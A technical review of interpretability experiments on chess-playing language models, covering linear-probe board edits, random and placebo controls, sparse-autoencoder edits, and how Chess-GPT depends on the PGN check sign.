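Overlap between the probe directions, as in the toy example with pawns on b2 and c2, would explain at least some of this. If Chess-GPT's directions combine a part for the square with a part for its contents, like those in Lee and colleagues' Othello probe, deleting one pawn also removes a little of what marks the others as pawns. The network may also have learned common pawn formations, in which case removing one pawn could make the rest of the formation less certain.

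In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen describes several other ways to delete a piece, all of which did worse than subtracting its vector:

- Adding the vector for an empty square as well as subtracting the pawn. This describes the target board more completely, since c2 should be empty and not merely free of pawns, but it lowered the success rate.
- Gradient descent on the activations, as in Li and colleagues' Othello edits, with an empty square as the goal.
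- Vector projection, a technique from earlier work on steering language models, which he tried as another way to set the scale for each position.

The failure of the empty-square vector is the most informative result, because a more complete description of the target board should have helped, or at least done no harm, if the network read the board exactly as the probe does. The vector may have failed because any added vector disturbs other squares, and this one did more harm elsewhere than good on c2. Karvonen adds that a more complicated method might have outperformed the simpler one with further tuning.

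### Whether the edit only silences one piece

These results, including the rise from 40.5% to 92.0%, don't prove that the network treats c2 as empty. Subtracting the vector may only make moves by the c2 pawn less probable. The network would then choose among its other moves, nearly all of which are legal on both boards, so it would score well on the target board even if its representation of the position hadn't changed.

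The explanations differ on moves that become legal only when the piece is gone. With no pawn on c2, White's queen can move from d3 to c2, or on to b1 if that square is empty. If the edit only stopped the network from moving the pawn, the network should still avoid such moves and its legal move rate on the original board should stay close to 99.9%, but the rate fell to 85.4%.

Karvonen attributes this drop to moves onto occupied squares. He doesn't calculate how common moves that fit only the target board must be, but his two legal move rates set a minimum. For the 16-layer network:

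(legal on target only) + (legal on both) = 92.0%

(legal on original only) + (legal on both) = 85.4%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(legal on target only) − (legal on original only) = 6.6%.

No share can be negative, so at least 6.6% of the edited network's moves (about 1,650 of 25,000) are legal only if the piece is gone. The maximum is 14.6%, the share of moves that are illegal on the original board.

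| Type of move | At the minimum | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal only with the piece gone | 6.6% | 14.6% |
| Legal on both boards | 85.4% | 77.4% |
| Legal only with the piece present | 0% | 8.0% |
| Illegal on both boards | 8.0% | 0% |

For the 8-layer network, the same calculation gives a minimum of 8.6% and a maximum of 18.2%. Before the edit, such moves could have made up at most 0.1% of the 16-layer network's output and 0.2% of the 8-layer network's, because the rest were legal on the original board. Besides stopping the network from moving the deleted piece, the edit therefore makes it play moves that the piece had been blocking.

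General damage to the board representation could produce some of these moves. A network that no longer represents its own pieces accurately might try to move onto any of their squares, including the one the experimenter emptied. But most such mistakes would be illegal on both boards. In the 16-layer network, at least 45% of the moves that are illegal on the original board (6.6 out of 14.6) are legal on the target board. Damage alone seems unlikely to produce so high a share, because these moves depend on one particular change to the board. Karvonen's experiment did not include a random edit of the same size, so we don't know how high the share would be by chance.

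The 6.6% is also an average over all positions, including those where the deletion opens up few or no new moves. A piece that was defending the deleted one can usually move to its square, but it is unknown how often the network would play such a move. A low figure could mean that the edit works only in some positions, or that it works in most but the new moves are seldom worth playing.

Karvonen doesn't separate moves that land on the emptied square from moves that pass through it. Moves through the square would be better evidence, because the network would have to account for the missing piece when working out another piece's path. A few of the target-only moves may reflect only a change in notation. When two knights can reach d2, PGN requires an extra letter to show which one moves, as in Nbd2. Deleting the other knight makes plain Nd2 correct.

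Deleting a piece may also make some moves illegal. If the piece was shielding its own king, removing it can put the king in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The network can respond correctly only if it also detects the check. Each such move raises the share of moves that are legal only on the original board, and so raises the minimum for target-only moves by the same amount.

A direction for a related concept is a more specific control than a random vector. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) illustrates why this matters in a different chess transformer, which has 270 million parameters. It studies absolute pins, in which a piece can't legally move because doing so would expose its king. Changing the activations along a "pin" direction altered the network's assessment of positions, but tests that included a placebo direction, built from a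 broader concept, showed that this was weaker evidence that the network uses pins than it first appeared. For Chess-GPT, a comparable test might subtract "my pawn on b2" and check whether moves through c2 remain rare.

### Editing one layer at a time

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer network at a single layer, using a larger scale to make up for the missing edits at other layers. These are the legal move rates on the target board:

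| Edited layer | Legal on target board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

The best single-layer edit reached 85.5%, compared with the 90.4% he got by editing several layers. Moving the edit one layer in either direction lowered the result by at least eight points, so he considers single-layer edits less robust. The paper's table lists the 85.5% under layer 5, but the caption attributes it to layer 4, probably because the table numbers layers from 1 and the caption from 0.

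The unedited network scores 41.0% on the target board, so the low figures should be compared with that baseline. An edit at layer 8 has almost no effect, probably because, as with late edits in Othello, no layers remain to turn the changed board into new moves.

Edits at layers 1 and 2 do worse than no edit. They must have disrupted the computation, because the score would have stayed near 41% if the network had ignored them or repaired the board afterwards. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* notes that linear probes can read very little information about the board from the activations after the first layer. A probe trained there still produces a direction for "my pawn on c2", but that direction probably reflects whatever cues the probe could find in the text. Subtracting a large multiple of it would damage information that the network needs to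 work out the position.

The edit therefore works only if the board is already represented in the activations and enough layers remain to turn it into a move. The probe is most accurate at layer 6, one or two layers after the best place to edit, depending on how the layers are numbered. Baldwin found a similar gap in Othello. A more accurate reading of the board is of little use for editing if the model has already begun to choose a move by that layer.

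The 16-layer network doesn't reach comparable probe accuracy until layer 12. It takes twice as many layers as the shallower network to compute a board that is only slightly more accurate. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

### How a transformer could compute the board

A chess program keeps a board in memory and updates it after each move, which usually changes only two squares. A transformer can't easily do this. According to the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* on LessWrong, a transformer computing a representation at one point in the text has no access to the same representation at earlier points. Attention at each layer uses only what earlier layers have produced.

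If an 8-layer network has a finished board after layer 5 at one move, layer 6 is the first layer that can retrieve and update that board at the next move. The two moves after that need layers 7 and 8, so the network runs out of layers after three moves. It therefore has to work out each position largely afresh from the moves in the text.

PGN makes this harder because it usually omits the start square. After "Nf3", a knight stands on f3 until it moves or the opponent captures it. A later "Ne5" may mean that this knight has left, but it could also refer to the other knight. To track whether f3 is still occupied, the network has to determine which knight could reach e5, and that can depend on earlier moves.

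Earlier work had not shown how linear board representations arise in chess-playing language models. Aaron Mei's 2025 machine learning workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, examined the internals of a transformer trained on PGN games and proposed an algorithm by which it computes the board. If the algorithm is confirmed, it would also allow more precise edits. An experimenter who knew which components place the pawn on c2 could switch them off for that square, instead of subtracting a vector that also disturbs the model's representation of the other pawns.

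## Board edits tested against random, patched and sparse-autoencoder edits

Karvonen's deletions changed Chess-GPT's moves, but he did not compare the deletions with other changes of the same size. Davis and colleagues, at the University of Central Florida, made that comparison on their own 12-layer network, trained on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. Its residual stream has 768 numbers. Each square is one token, so an ordinary move takes two. The network's suggested moves were legal 99.9% of the time in games it had not trained on. Most of the errors came just after a pawn promotion, which produces only about one token in a thousand.

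Their probes label pieces "white" and "black" instead of "mine" and "yours". Except for promotions, this does no harm, because they also trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns. The best probes, at layers 7 and 8, got 95% of squares right, or about three wrong per board. Karvonen's best got 99.6%. A probe given only the latest token and its position in the text, before any layer had run, reached 78%.

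### Legal move probability mass

Karvonen sampled moves and counted the legal ones. Davis and colleagues add up probabilities instead. If the network gives token v the probability y(v), then the legal move probability mass on a board B is

P(y | B) = the sum of y(v) over every token v that is legal on B.

Suppose White is to move and the network gives probabilities of 0.60 to c2, 0.25 to g1, 0.14 to d2 and 0.01 to an empty square. The legal mass on the real board is 0.99. On a target board without the c2 pawn, the same probabilities give a legal mass of 0.39. A successful edit would shift the 0.60 to pieces that can still move. The measure uses the whole distribution, so it avoids the noise of sampling a few moves.

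In one respect the test is easier than Karvonen's. For each position, the researchers deleted the piece on the square that the network rated most likely. They discarded the rare cases where that square was empty, so nearly all the tests must occur where the network chooses which piece to move. Any piece with at least one legal move counts as a legal choice there. If deleting the c2 pawn opens a path for the queen, the score usually doesn't change, because the queen could already move somewhere else. The measure therefore misses most of the newly opened moves, which were the best evidence in Karvonen's experiment that the network treats the square as empty. An edit would score close to 100% if it only stopped the network from choosing the deleted piece and divided that piece's probability proportionally among the others.

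Davis and colleagues scale every edit to the size of the activations:

x′ = x + η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ · u / ‖u‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and LayerNorm is the rescaling at a layer's input. All edits with the same η are therefore equally large, whatever their direction. To delete a piece, the researchers set u to the negative of the probe's direction for that piece.

### Random vectors and later positions

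The main experiment covers 498,058 edits with η = 0.5, made at points up to the 35th token of a game, or about the ninth move. Before any edit, the network gave 99.7% of its probability to tokens that were legal on the real board. After a probe edit, it gave 88.8% to tokens that were legal on the target board. The unedited network scored 41.0% on target boards in a second set of tests, so the edit removed about 81% of the illegal probability. Karvonen's 92% corresponds to removing 87% of the illegal moves, though the two measures are not quite the same. The scores have a standard deviation of 19 points, which is large for an average so near the maximum, so most edits must have worked well while a minority failed badly.

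A random vector of the same length left the network's top move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edit. This answers one objection to Karvonen's result, that any edit of that size might change the network's top move.

The comparison is a weaker test than it looks, however. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, with a typical cosine of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A random edit with η = 0.5 therefore moves the activations along "white pawn on c2" only as far as a probe edit with η = 0.018 would, and about as little along every other direction the network uses. The experiment shows that the network tolerates noise spread over all directions. It does not test an equally large push along another meaningful direction.

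The third kind of edit, which Davis and colleagues call a patch, combined many directions at once. They took the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game, scaled them to the same length and added them to the current ones. The legal mass fell to 55.0% on the original board and was 62.0% on the later board. They conclude that the random vectors contain too little information and the patches too much, while the probe vectors contain about the right amount.

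Blending is a simpler explanation for the damage. Activation patching usually replaces one state with another, but this patch added the later state to the original at half strength, so the network had to work with a mixture of two positions. When Baldwin fully replaced Othello-GPT's activations at a single layer, the predicted moves followed the new board. Davis and colleagues also give no score for the unedited network on the later board, so 62.0% could be a rise or a fall. The patch result shows that adding a realistic state to another can do harm, but it is little evidence of what a full replacement would do.

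### Moving the opponent's pawns

One worked example meets the objection that an edit may only silence the deleted piece. After the moves e2e4 d7d5, an opening called the Scandinavian Defence, White's pawn on e4 can capture on d5 or advance to e5. The network gives e4 a probability of 75.8% as the next start square. Davis and colleagues then changed only Black's pawns:

u = (black pawn on d7) + (black pawn on e5) − (black pawn on d5) − (black pawn on e7)

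This describes the board after e2e4 e7e5, where White's e4 pawn is blocked by a black pawn and has nothing to capture. After the edit, the network gave the e4 pawn a negligible probability and the d2 pawn 76%. Most of the rest went to the knight on g1.

The edit leaves White's e4 pawn alone. For the probability of its move to collapse, the network's later layers must combine the new positions of Black's pawns with the way a white pawn moves, as a network that uses a board would. The edit was also weaker per square than a deletion, because the researchers scale the sum of the four directions as one vector. If the directions are roughly perpendicular and equal in length, each change gets half the length of a single edit.

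The new choice is less convincing than the loss of the old one. After e2e4 e7e5, human players most often move the knight from g1, so a network trained on their games should prefer g1 over d2. Davis and colleagues don't show what the unedited network predicts after the real moves e2e4 e7e5, which would be the natural comparison. The edit seems to have changed which moves the network treats as legal without fully reproducing what it would play in that position. This is also a single example, and nobody has reported a success rate for such edits over thousands of positions.

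A January 2026 preprint of the same study breaks the deletions down by layer and by square. Edits before layer 2 had very little effect, and edits between layers 3 and 7 worked best. As in Chess-GPT, the best layers to edit came somewhat before the layers where the probes were most accurate, which here were 7 and 8. Davis and colleagues explain that early edits fail because the network has not yet encoded the board, and late edits fail because it has already used that information. Karvonen's edits at the first two layers did worse than no edit. He used larger scales for single layers, which may account for the difference.

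A breakdown by square of about 286,000 deletions of black pieces showed that they worked consistently for most pieces and squares. The clearest exception was a black queen on White's back row, especially on a1. The researchers suspect a link with promotion, because black pawns promote on that row and the network handles promotions poorly. Work on Othello had raised the concern that a network might learn each region of the board separately, so that a good average could hide squares where edits fail. This chess network seems to have few such squares.

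### How strong an edit should be

In an earlier experiment, Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, varied η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 over the first 25 moves of 500 games. The best value depended on how far the game had gone. They approximate it for move x by

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x).

This gives 0.56 for move 1, 0.39 for move 2 and 0.305 for move 5. With a suitable value, such as 0.3, the model put an average of 92% of its probability on moves that were legal on the target board, for every move except the first. The range of values that work narrows as the game goes on.

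The formula is nearly constant for most of a game, coming within 0.013 of its final value by move 4. In practice, this means using stronger edits for the first two or three moves and a strength of 0.3 after that. This fits Karvonen's finding that calculating a separate scale for every position did no better than one fixed scale. The formula also suggests that the 88.8% in the larger experiment slightly understates what probe edits can do, because η = 0.5 is above the recommended strength for every move after the first.

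Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the decay occurs because each new token contributes, on average, proportionally less to the residual stream than the tokens before it, so a smaller edit is enough. They think the range narrows because the stream holds more detailed information later in the game, which a large edit can overwrite. They did not test either idea. It is hard to see how the first would work, because each token has its own vector in the residual stream and the edit is already scaled to that vector's normalised length.

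The first move fits the rule worst. It needs a larger η, and overshooting does little harm. This may be because every game starts from the same position, so the network can predict White's first move from the frequency of openings without using a board. Editing the board would then have little effect until the edit was large enough to disturb the prediction in some other way. If this is right, the decay in the formula partly reflects the network's growing dependence on the board during the opening moves. One could test this by measuring whether the required η falls more slowly in openings that are very common in the training data.

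### Edits built from sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can find only what the experimenter has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f is a weight that can't be negative, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises errors in the rewritten vector and also penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing, such as a knight on f3, so that an experimenter could change that thing and nothing else.

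Davis and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of their network, with 12,288 features for 768 dimensions. On average, about 14 features were active at a time. They obtained edit directions in two ways. In the first, they trained a linear probe on the feature weights and converted the result back into a direction in the residual stream. In the second, they applied contrastive activations to the feature weights, comparing boards with and without a given piece.

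Both kinds of edit scored about 41% on the target board, which the study's abstract compares with the 88% for ordinary probes. But making no edit also scores 41.0%. This is because the network puts about 60% of its probability on its most likely move, and most of the rest on moves that stay legal when the piece that makes that move is removed. The autoencoder edits therefore had almost no effect, much like random vectors. Their improvement over no edit is statistically significant, but with 403,848 edits even a tiny difference would be.

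Davis and colleagues argue that the main cause is the autoencoder's training objective, which doesn't reward dividing the activations into chess concepts. They think this matters more than any information lost to sparsity. The autoencoder may merge unrelated facts into one feature whenever that helps it rebuild the vector, so its features don't match pieces and squares.

Their own probe results suggest that lost information matters more than they allow. These are the shares of squares that linear probes classified correctly:

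| Layer | From the activations | From the autoencoder's features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 77% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% |
| 5 | 93% | 78% |
| 7 | 95% | 81% |
| 8 | 95% | 84% |
| 10 | 93% | 88% |
| 12 | 94% | 87% |

At layers 3 to 6, where ordinary edits work well, probes on the features recover no more of the board than a probe before the first layer, about 78%. The rewritten vector is a weighted sum of the features, so any linear probe that works on the vector would also work on the features. Unless the probes were trained badly, the autoencoders at those layers lost most of the information about the board that the network had computed.

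This can happen even when the rewritten vectors look accurate. Their average cosine with the originals was 0.97, but two vectors with that cosine can still differ by a perpendicular part 24% as long as the original, which is large enough to contain the information about the board. Running the network on the rewritten vectors also raised its average penalty per token by 0.25, which means that it gave the correct next token a probability about 22% lower, on a geometric average. A board can have up to 32 pieces, so fourteen active features would leave most of them without one, unless a single feature covers several pieces.

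The setup limits the conclusion in two other ways. The edits used the same procedure as the ordinary probe edits. Its η = 0.5 came from tests of probe vectors, and the study reports no separate search for a value that suits the autoencoder directions. The researchers also did not try the most direct method, which is to find a feature that responds to the piece and switch it off.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen and others, 2024) gives a more favourable picture of autoencoders. It uses chess and Othello as a benchmark because the correct list of facts about the board is known, whereas no such list is known for ordinary language. The chess model was the 8-layer version of Chess-GPT. For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations from the sixth layer and scored them in two ways.

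The first score, coverage, measures whether single features match single facts. For each fact, such as "my knight is on f3", it takes the F1 score of the feature that detects the fact best, then averages these scores over all facts. The other score, board reconstruction, allows several features to represent the same fact. It uses every feature that is at least 95% reliable when active, and puts a piece on a square if any feature for that piece and square is active.

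| Game and score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 shows how autoencoders divide up the board. If five features were each active in a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise, each one alone would miss four knights in five and have an F1 score of only 0.33, but together they would detect every knight. Features for common groups of pieces would behave like this. To delete the knight, an experimenter would have to know which feature was active, and changing it would also affect whatever else that feature represents.

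This agrees with Davis and colleagues that autoencoder features do not line up well with single pieces, but it suggests that the features preserve more of the board. Even without the easy cases of empty squares and pieces on their starting squares, the best chess autoencoder scored 0.85. The scores are the best from hundreds of autoencoders, whereas Davis and colleagues used one design, so their failure may come partly from the particular autoencoders they trained. The benchmark measures only what features detect, so it can't show whether better autoencoders would make good editing tools. It also relies on a hand-picked list of facts, so a network that organises the game in some other useful way would lose points.

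Davis and colleagues also cite evidence from outside chess. In a comparison on 113 datasets, probes built on autoencoders beat strong ordinary probes on only a few. So far, there is little reason to prefer an autoencoder for changing a fact that the experimenter can already label.

### The same position by different moves

Different move orders can lead to the same position. For example, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 and g1f3 e7e5 e2e4 leave every piece on the same square. If the network works from a board, its activations should be similar in both games, and the same edit should work in both. Davis and colleagues tested the first prediction. They selected positions reached by at least ten of 200,000 move sequences, and compared the activations from sequences that reached the same position with those from unrelated sequences.

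Within a group, the average cosine was higher than for unrelated sequences by 0.04 before the first layer, 0.24 after layer 1, 0.58 after layer 8 and 0.70 after layer 12. Chance can't explain these differences. The researchers conclude that the network's representation is path independent, meaning that it depends on the position and not on the moves that led to it.

Shared moves could explain much of the similarity. Two sequences that reach the same position usually contain most of the same moves, while unrelated sequences may share few moves and differ greatly in length. A network that kept only a loose list of the moves played, without any board, would also pass this test. This seems to happen at layer 1, where similarity has already risen to 0.24 even though a probe can recover hardly more of the board than it could from the latest token and its place in the text.

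Similarity keeps rising from layer 8 to layer 12, while probe accuracy falls slightly. This may be because the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and any networks that predict well will make similar predictions from the same position. The middle layers offer the best evidence, since similarity and probe accuracy rise together there, but shared moves could be a cause there too.

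A fairer comparison would match each pair with another pair that has as many moves in common but ends in different positions. If the activations were still much closer for the pairs with the same position, shared moves could not explain the difference. Another test would take an edit that works after one move order and apply it, unchanged, after the other. Davis and colleagues say that path independence makes such edits feasible, but they measured only how similar the activations were.

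Complete path independence would be a fault, because a network has to keep some of the game's history to play legally. Two games can have every piece on the same square and still allow different moves, since the right to castle depends on earlier moves.

### A placebo with a larger effect

The study of pins mentioned earlier, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, shows what can go wrong when random vectors are the only control. Its transformer receives the position directly, so it doesn't have to infer the board from a list of moves. A linear probe detected pins much better than the controls, which included probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

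The researchers pushed the activations equally hard along the pin direction and the placebo direction. The placebo represented any king in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, whether or not a piece was pinned. It changed the network's estimate of the position's value more than the pin edit did. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the placebo hardly changes the probe's reading of pins, and its effect can't have come from adding or removing a pin. The estimate is evidently sensitive to several directions, so a change in it doesn't show that pins were the reason. The pin edit often changed the estimate but rarely changed the move the network recommended.

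A random vector could not have revealed this problem. It is nearly perpendicular to both the placebo direction and the pin direction, so it would have had little effect, and the pin edit would have seemed specific by comparison. If an edit has more effect than a random vector, its direction influences the network's behavior, but the direction may not represent the concept the experimenter named it after.

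The same caution applies to the parts of a network. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* re-examines an attention head in Maia-3, another chess transformer. The researchers had thought the head detected knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and their earlier causal tests had supported that reading. When they built positions designed to separate the possible explanations, they found that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

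*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies a stricter standard to language models. It copies the outputs of chosen attention heads from one prompt into another. The effect counts only if it is larger than both the effect of copying from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens and the effect of copying the outputs of the same number of heads chosen at random from outside the circuit.

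The board edits are less exposed to this problem than the pin edits. Davis and colleagues scored the output against a particular board rather than only checking whether it changed, and in the Scandinavian example, changes to black pawns stopped a white pawn from moving. But the legal mass on the target board rises whenever an edit takes probability away from the deleted piece's moves, whatever the reason. A good placebo would target the right square but the wrong piece. With a white pawn on c2, the experimenter could subtract the direction for a white knight on c2 at the same strength. This edit shouldn't remove the pawn from the network's representation of the board if the network uses the direction as the probe does, so the network should keep choosing moves for the pawn.

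## The missing check sign: when the model reads notation instead of the board

A board edit changes the decoded position and leaves the text alone. Two short projects on the 8-layer Chess-GPT instead changed the text without changing the position. They removed one character, the check sign, and the network began to play many illegal moves.

PGN marks check, an attack on the enemy king, with the character "+". A reader who knows where the pieces stand can work out the check without it. The *PGN-Standard*, which defines the notation, never uses the sign to tell two moves apart and allows a program reading a game to insert it where it is missing.

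A player in check must move the king, capture the attacker or block its path. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 4.Bb5 Bb4+, the check prevents White from castling or taking the pawn on e5, both of which would otherwise be legal. If the plus sign is removed from "Bb4+", a network that works out checks from the board should still avoid these moves, but one that depends on the sign may castle.

### Thirty features for check

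Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, started with a sparse autoencoder from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They chose 30 of its 4,096 features that the earlier work had rated as excellent at detecting when the player to move is in check. When one of these features is active, the player is almost always in check, but each feature misses many checks.

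Some features are more specific than the check sign. One responds to checks from a knight, another to checks from a rook or queen above the king, and a third to checks from a rook or queen at the side. The text names the piece that has just moved, so the network could get "knight" from the text alone. "Above" and "at the side" depend on where the king stands, which suggests that these features combine the notation with the board. The descriptions are approximate, and almost every feature had exceptions.

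To test whether the features affect the moves, Kutasov and Steinberg set them to 30% of their maximum. They also kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder can't rebuild, so the edit amounts to

x′ = x + Σ (0.3mᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ its current weight and mᵢ its maximum. The network's score for "K", the first letter of a king move, rose strongly whether or not White was in check. Players move their kings much more often when in check, so this is the expected response.

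The edit also raised the scores of characters that can't begin a move. Kutasov and Steinberg did not compare it with an equally large edit to unrelated features, or test whether the king would move out of the line of attack. The result shows that the features can influence king moves, but it is less specific than a board edit scored against a target position.

### Deleting the sign

Kutasov and Steinberg first cut game texts off just before a "+", and the network predicted the sign about 97% of the time. They then deleted the sign from Black's last move, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26.", and had the network predict White's reply. The 30 features were almost never active, and the share of legal moves fell from about 100% to 60%.

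They were surprised that it stayed as high as 60%. A player choosing at random among moves that ignore the check would do much worse, so they concluded that the network keeps some information about the check. But the network doesn't choose at random, and the natural reply to a check is often a move that would be played anyway. If the opening above continues 5.Bd2 Bxd2+, White will want to recapture on d2 with or without the check, and all four ways of doing so are legal. A network with no information about the check could still play a legal move there. Without a count of such positions, we can't tell from the 60% how much information about the check the network keeps.

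### Fine-tuning without the sign

A team of four at an Oxford bootcamp then tried to remove the dependence on the check sign, "+", by fine-tuning, which means training the finished network further on a small set of new examples. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf describes how they deleted every "+" from 10,000 games and trained the network on the result. They measured how often it chose a legal move when in check, and how often it chose the same move with and without the sign.

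| Network | Legal, sign present | Legal, sign removed | Same move in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 97.9% | 92.2% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning cut the gap in legal moves from 41.7 points to 5.7. Yusuf also takes the rise in matching moves as evidence that the network has become more consistent, but most of that rise follows from the smaller gap. The original network's answers could match at most about 58% of the time, because many of its moves were illegal when the sign was removed. Among legal replies to the unmarked check, about three in four matched the reply to the marked one before fine-tuning, and about two in three did afterward.

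Both projects were small. Kutasov and Steinberg spent five days on theirs, the final project of a training course, and warn that it may contain bugs. The bootcamp team called its work a mini-project, and the bootcamp lasts two weeks, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4 deadline May 8th* (2026). Neither write-up gives margins of error for the legal move rates. The drop is probably real, since both teams measured nearly the same figure, but they tested the same network.

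The bootcamp team had less success with "x", the sign for a capture. Removing it from the input lowered the original network's legal moves from 99.1% to 89.6%. A smaller drop makes sense, because "Nxe5" and "Ne5" describe the same move and lead to the same position. But after fine-tuning on 1,000 games without the sign, only about 44% of the network's moves were legal. After fine-tuning on 10,000 games, 49% were legal with the sign in the input and 45% without it.

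Yusuf suggests that "x" may be more basic to how the network reads a move, since it is in the middle of the notation, or that the training setup was unsuitable. The scoring could also be at fault, because a network trained on games without "x" would learn to write its own captures without it, and a strict checking program would reject them. The *PGN-Standard* suggests that programs accept such moves, but Yusuf doesn't say whether the team's program did.

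In another test, the team added "+" at random places where there was no check and fine-tuned the network on the corrupted games. The share of legal moves fell to 50 or 51%. Yusuf concludes that the network relies heavily on the sign. However, the share was just as low when the test games contained no false signs, so the training had damaged the network's overall play. Adding a false sign to the original network's input would better test how it responds to one.

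### A shortcut or a trusted sign

Yusuf proposes that the network learned a shortcut. Every check in its training games was marked with a "+", so it could learn to restrict its moves after the sign without working out checks from the pieces. The drop to 57.6% and the inactive features fit this explanation.

The 97% does not fit it well. When the network predicts a "+", the sign is not yet in the text, so the prediction has to be based on the moves. Some of these predictions may need little knowledge of the board. For example, a bishop that captures on f7 early in the game nearly always gives check. Neither team reports how often the network predicts a "+" after a move that doesn't give check, though a network that often made this mistake would be poor at continuing game records.

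The bootcamp team's own test of checkmates supports the same conclusion. PGN marks checkmate with "#" instead of "+". On 1,000 checkmates, with all "+" and "#" signs removed from the input, the original network correctly predicted "#" 72.9% of the time. Across this run and a second one that kept the "+" signs, 99.5% of its errors were predicting "+" instead of "#". It therefore detected an attack on the king in well over 99% of cases, but often failed to detect that the king had no escape.

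The network may therefore detect the check from the board and then discount it because the sign is missing. For a system trained on these games, that is reasonable. By Bayes' rule,

odds of check = (odds from the board) × P(no sign | check) / P(no sign | no check).

Suppose the position on the board alone implies a 97% chance of check, or odds of about 32 to 1. If only one check in 10,000 lacked its sign in training, a missing sign would reduce the odds to 32 to 10,000, or about 0.3%. The best prediction would then be an ordinary move, even if the network had detected an apparent attack on the king. Both this explanation and a shortcut predict that the network will ignore an unmarked check, so the drop to 57.6% fits them equally well.

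The order of computation could also explain the drop. The network predicts the "+" at the last character of Black's move, perhaps using layers near the end of the stack. It chooses White's move a few characters later, where a result from layer 7 could be used only at layer 8. A "+" in the text is available from layer 1, so the network can use it in time. Without the sign, the network would have to work out the check again at the full stop, with few layers left after it has worked out the board position. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring the layer at which the check first becomes readable.

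The 30 features' failure to activate is weak evidence for any of these explanations. They were selected for detecting checks in normal games, where the sign is always present, so the selection could have missed a separate signal for unmarked checks. Experiments on other networks show that such a signal might survive or disappear. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a small network to output both an easy property of its input and a harder one. The network learned both, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in its activations. An autoencoder trained to rebuild activations could easily miss the smaller signal.

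*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained image classifiers that could use either of two properties, such as colour and shape, to get the right answer. One property was always much easier to decode than the other, which was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network. This is closer to a true shortcut than Chess-GPT's use of the "+", because Chess-GPT is also trained to predict the "+" itself, which favours keeping the harder computation.

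The small amount of fine-tuning suggests that it mostly exposed a way of computing checks that the network already had, though Yusuf believes it forced the network to develop a new one. The 10,000 games, about one for every 1,600 in the original training set, taught the network that a missing check sign no longer means anything. This raises the ratio on the right of the equation above to 1, so the evidence from the board counts again.

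Checks are also slow to learn from scratch. When Toshniwal and colleagues increased their training set from 15,000 games to 200,000, errors about which kind of piece stood on a square fell from 168 to 1 per 1,000 tests, but moves that left the player's own king in check fell only from 40 to 12. This is only a loose comparison with Chess-GPT, which already tracked the board and might have learned a new check detector quickly. If the order of computation was the problem, fine-tuning may have taught the network to repeat an old calculation at a new point in the text. Repeating Kutasov and Steinberg's test on the fine-tuned network would show whether the old check features now respond to unmarked checks.

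### Consequences for board edits

A network can have a usable internal board and still take some facts from the text. Deleting the "+" changes none of the 64 squares, so a probe might read the position perfectly while the network castles out of check. The network's internal board could also change to fit the missing sign, for instance by including a piece between the bishop and the king. Neither team ran a board probe on the altered text.

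This makes the results of Karvonen's deletions harder to interpret. Removing a piece that shields its own king puts the king in check on the target board, but the text contains no "+" to mark the check. Chess-GPT will probably miss many of these checks, and the resulting illegal moves will count against the edit even if the piece has disappeared from the model's internal board. This may explain some of the 8% of moves that were illegal on the target board.

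Editing could also make the board and the notation disagree, though nobody has reported such a test. After "Bb4+" in the opening above, an experimenter could delete that bishop from the decoded board and leave the "+" in the text. The network would be following the board if castling became likely, and the notation if it kept responding as if in check.

Models trained on UCI, such as the one Davis and colleagues edited, have no check sign to rely on, so they avoid this problem. A network can also learn to play legally without the sign. Balogh and Jelasity report 99.85% legal moves for their UCI model, about the same as Chess-GPT.

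That average includes few checks, however, and UCI models struggle with them. When Toshniwal and colleagues prompted their model with the piece that the human player moved next, the model's answer left its king in check in 8 of 53 cases where the king was already under attack, but in only 4 of 936 other cases. When prompted with other movable pieces, it failed in 18 of the 53 cases with a check. The counts are small, and so was the training set, but the errors suggest that a network without the check sign has to learn a difficult computation and may not learn it well.

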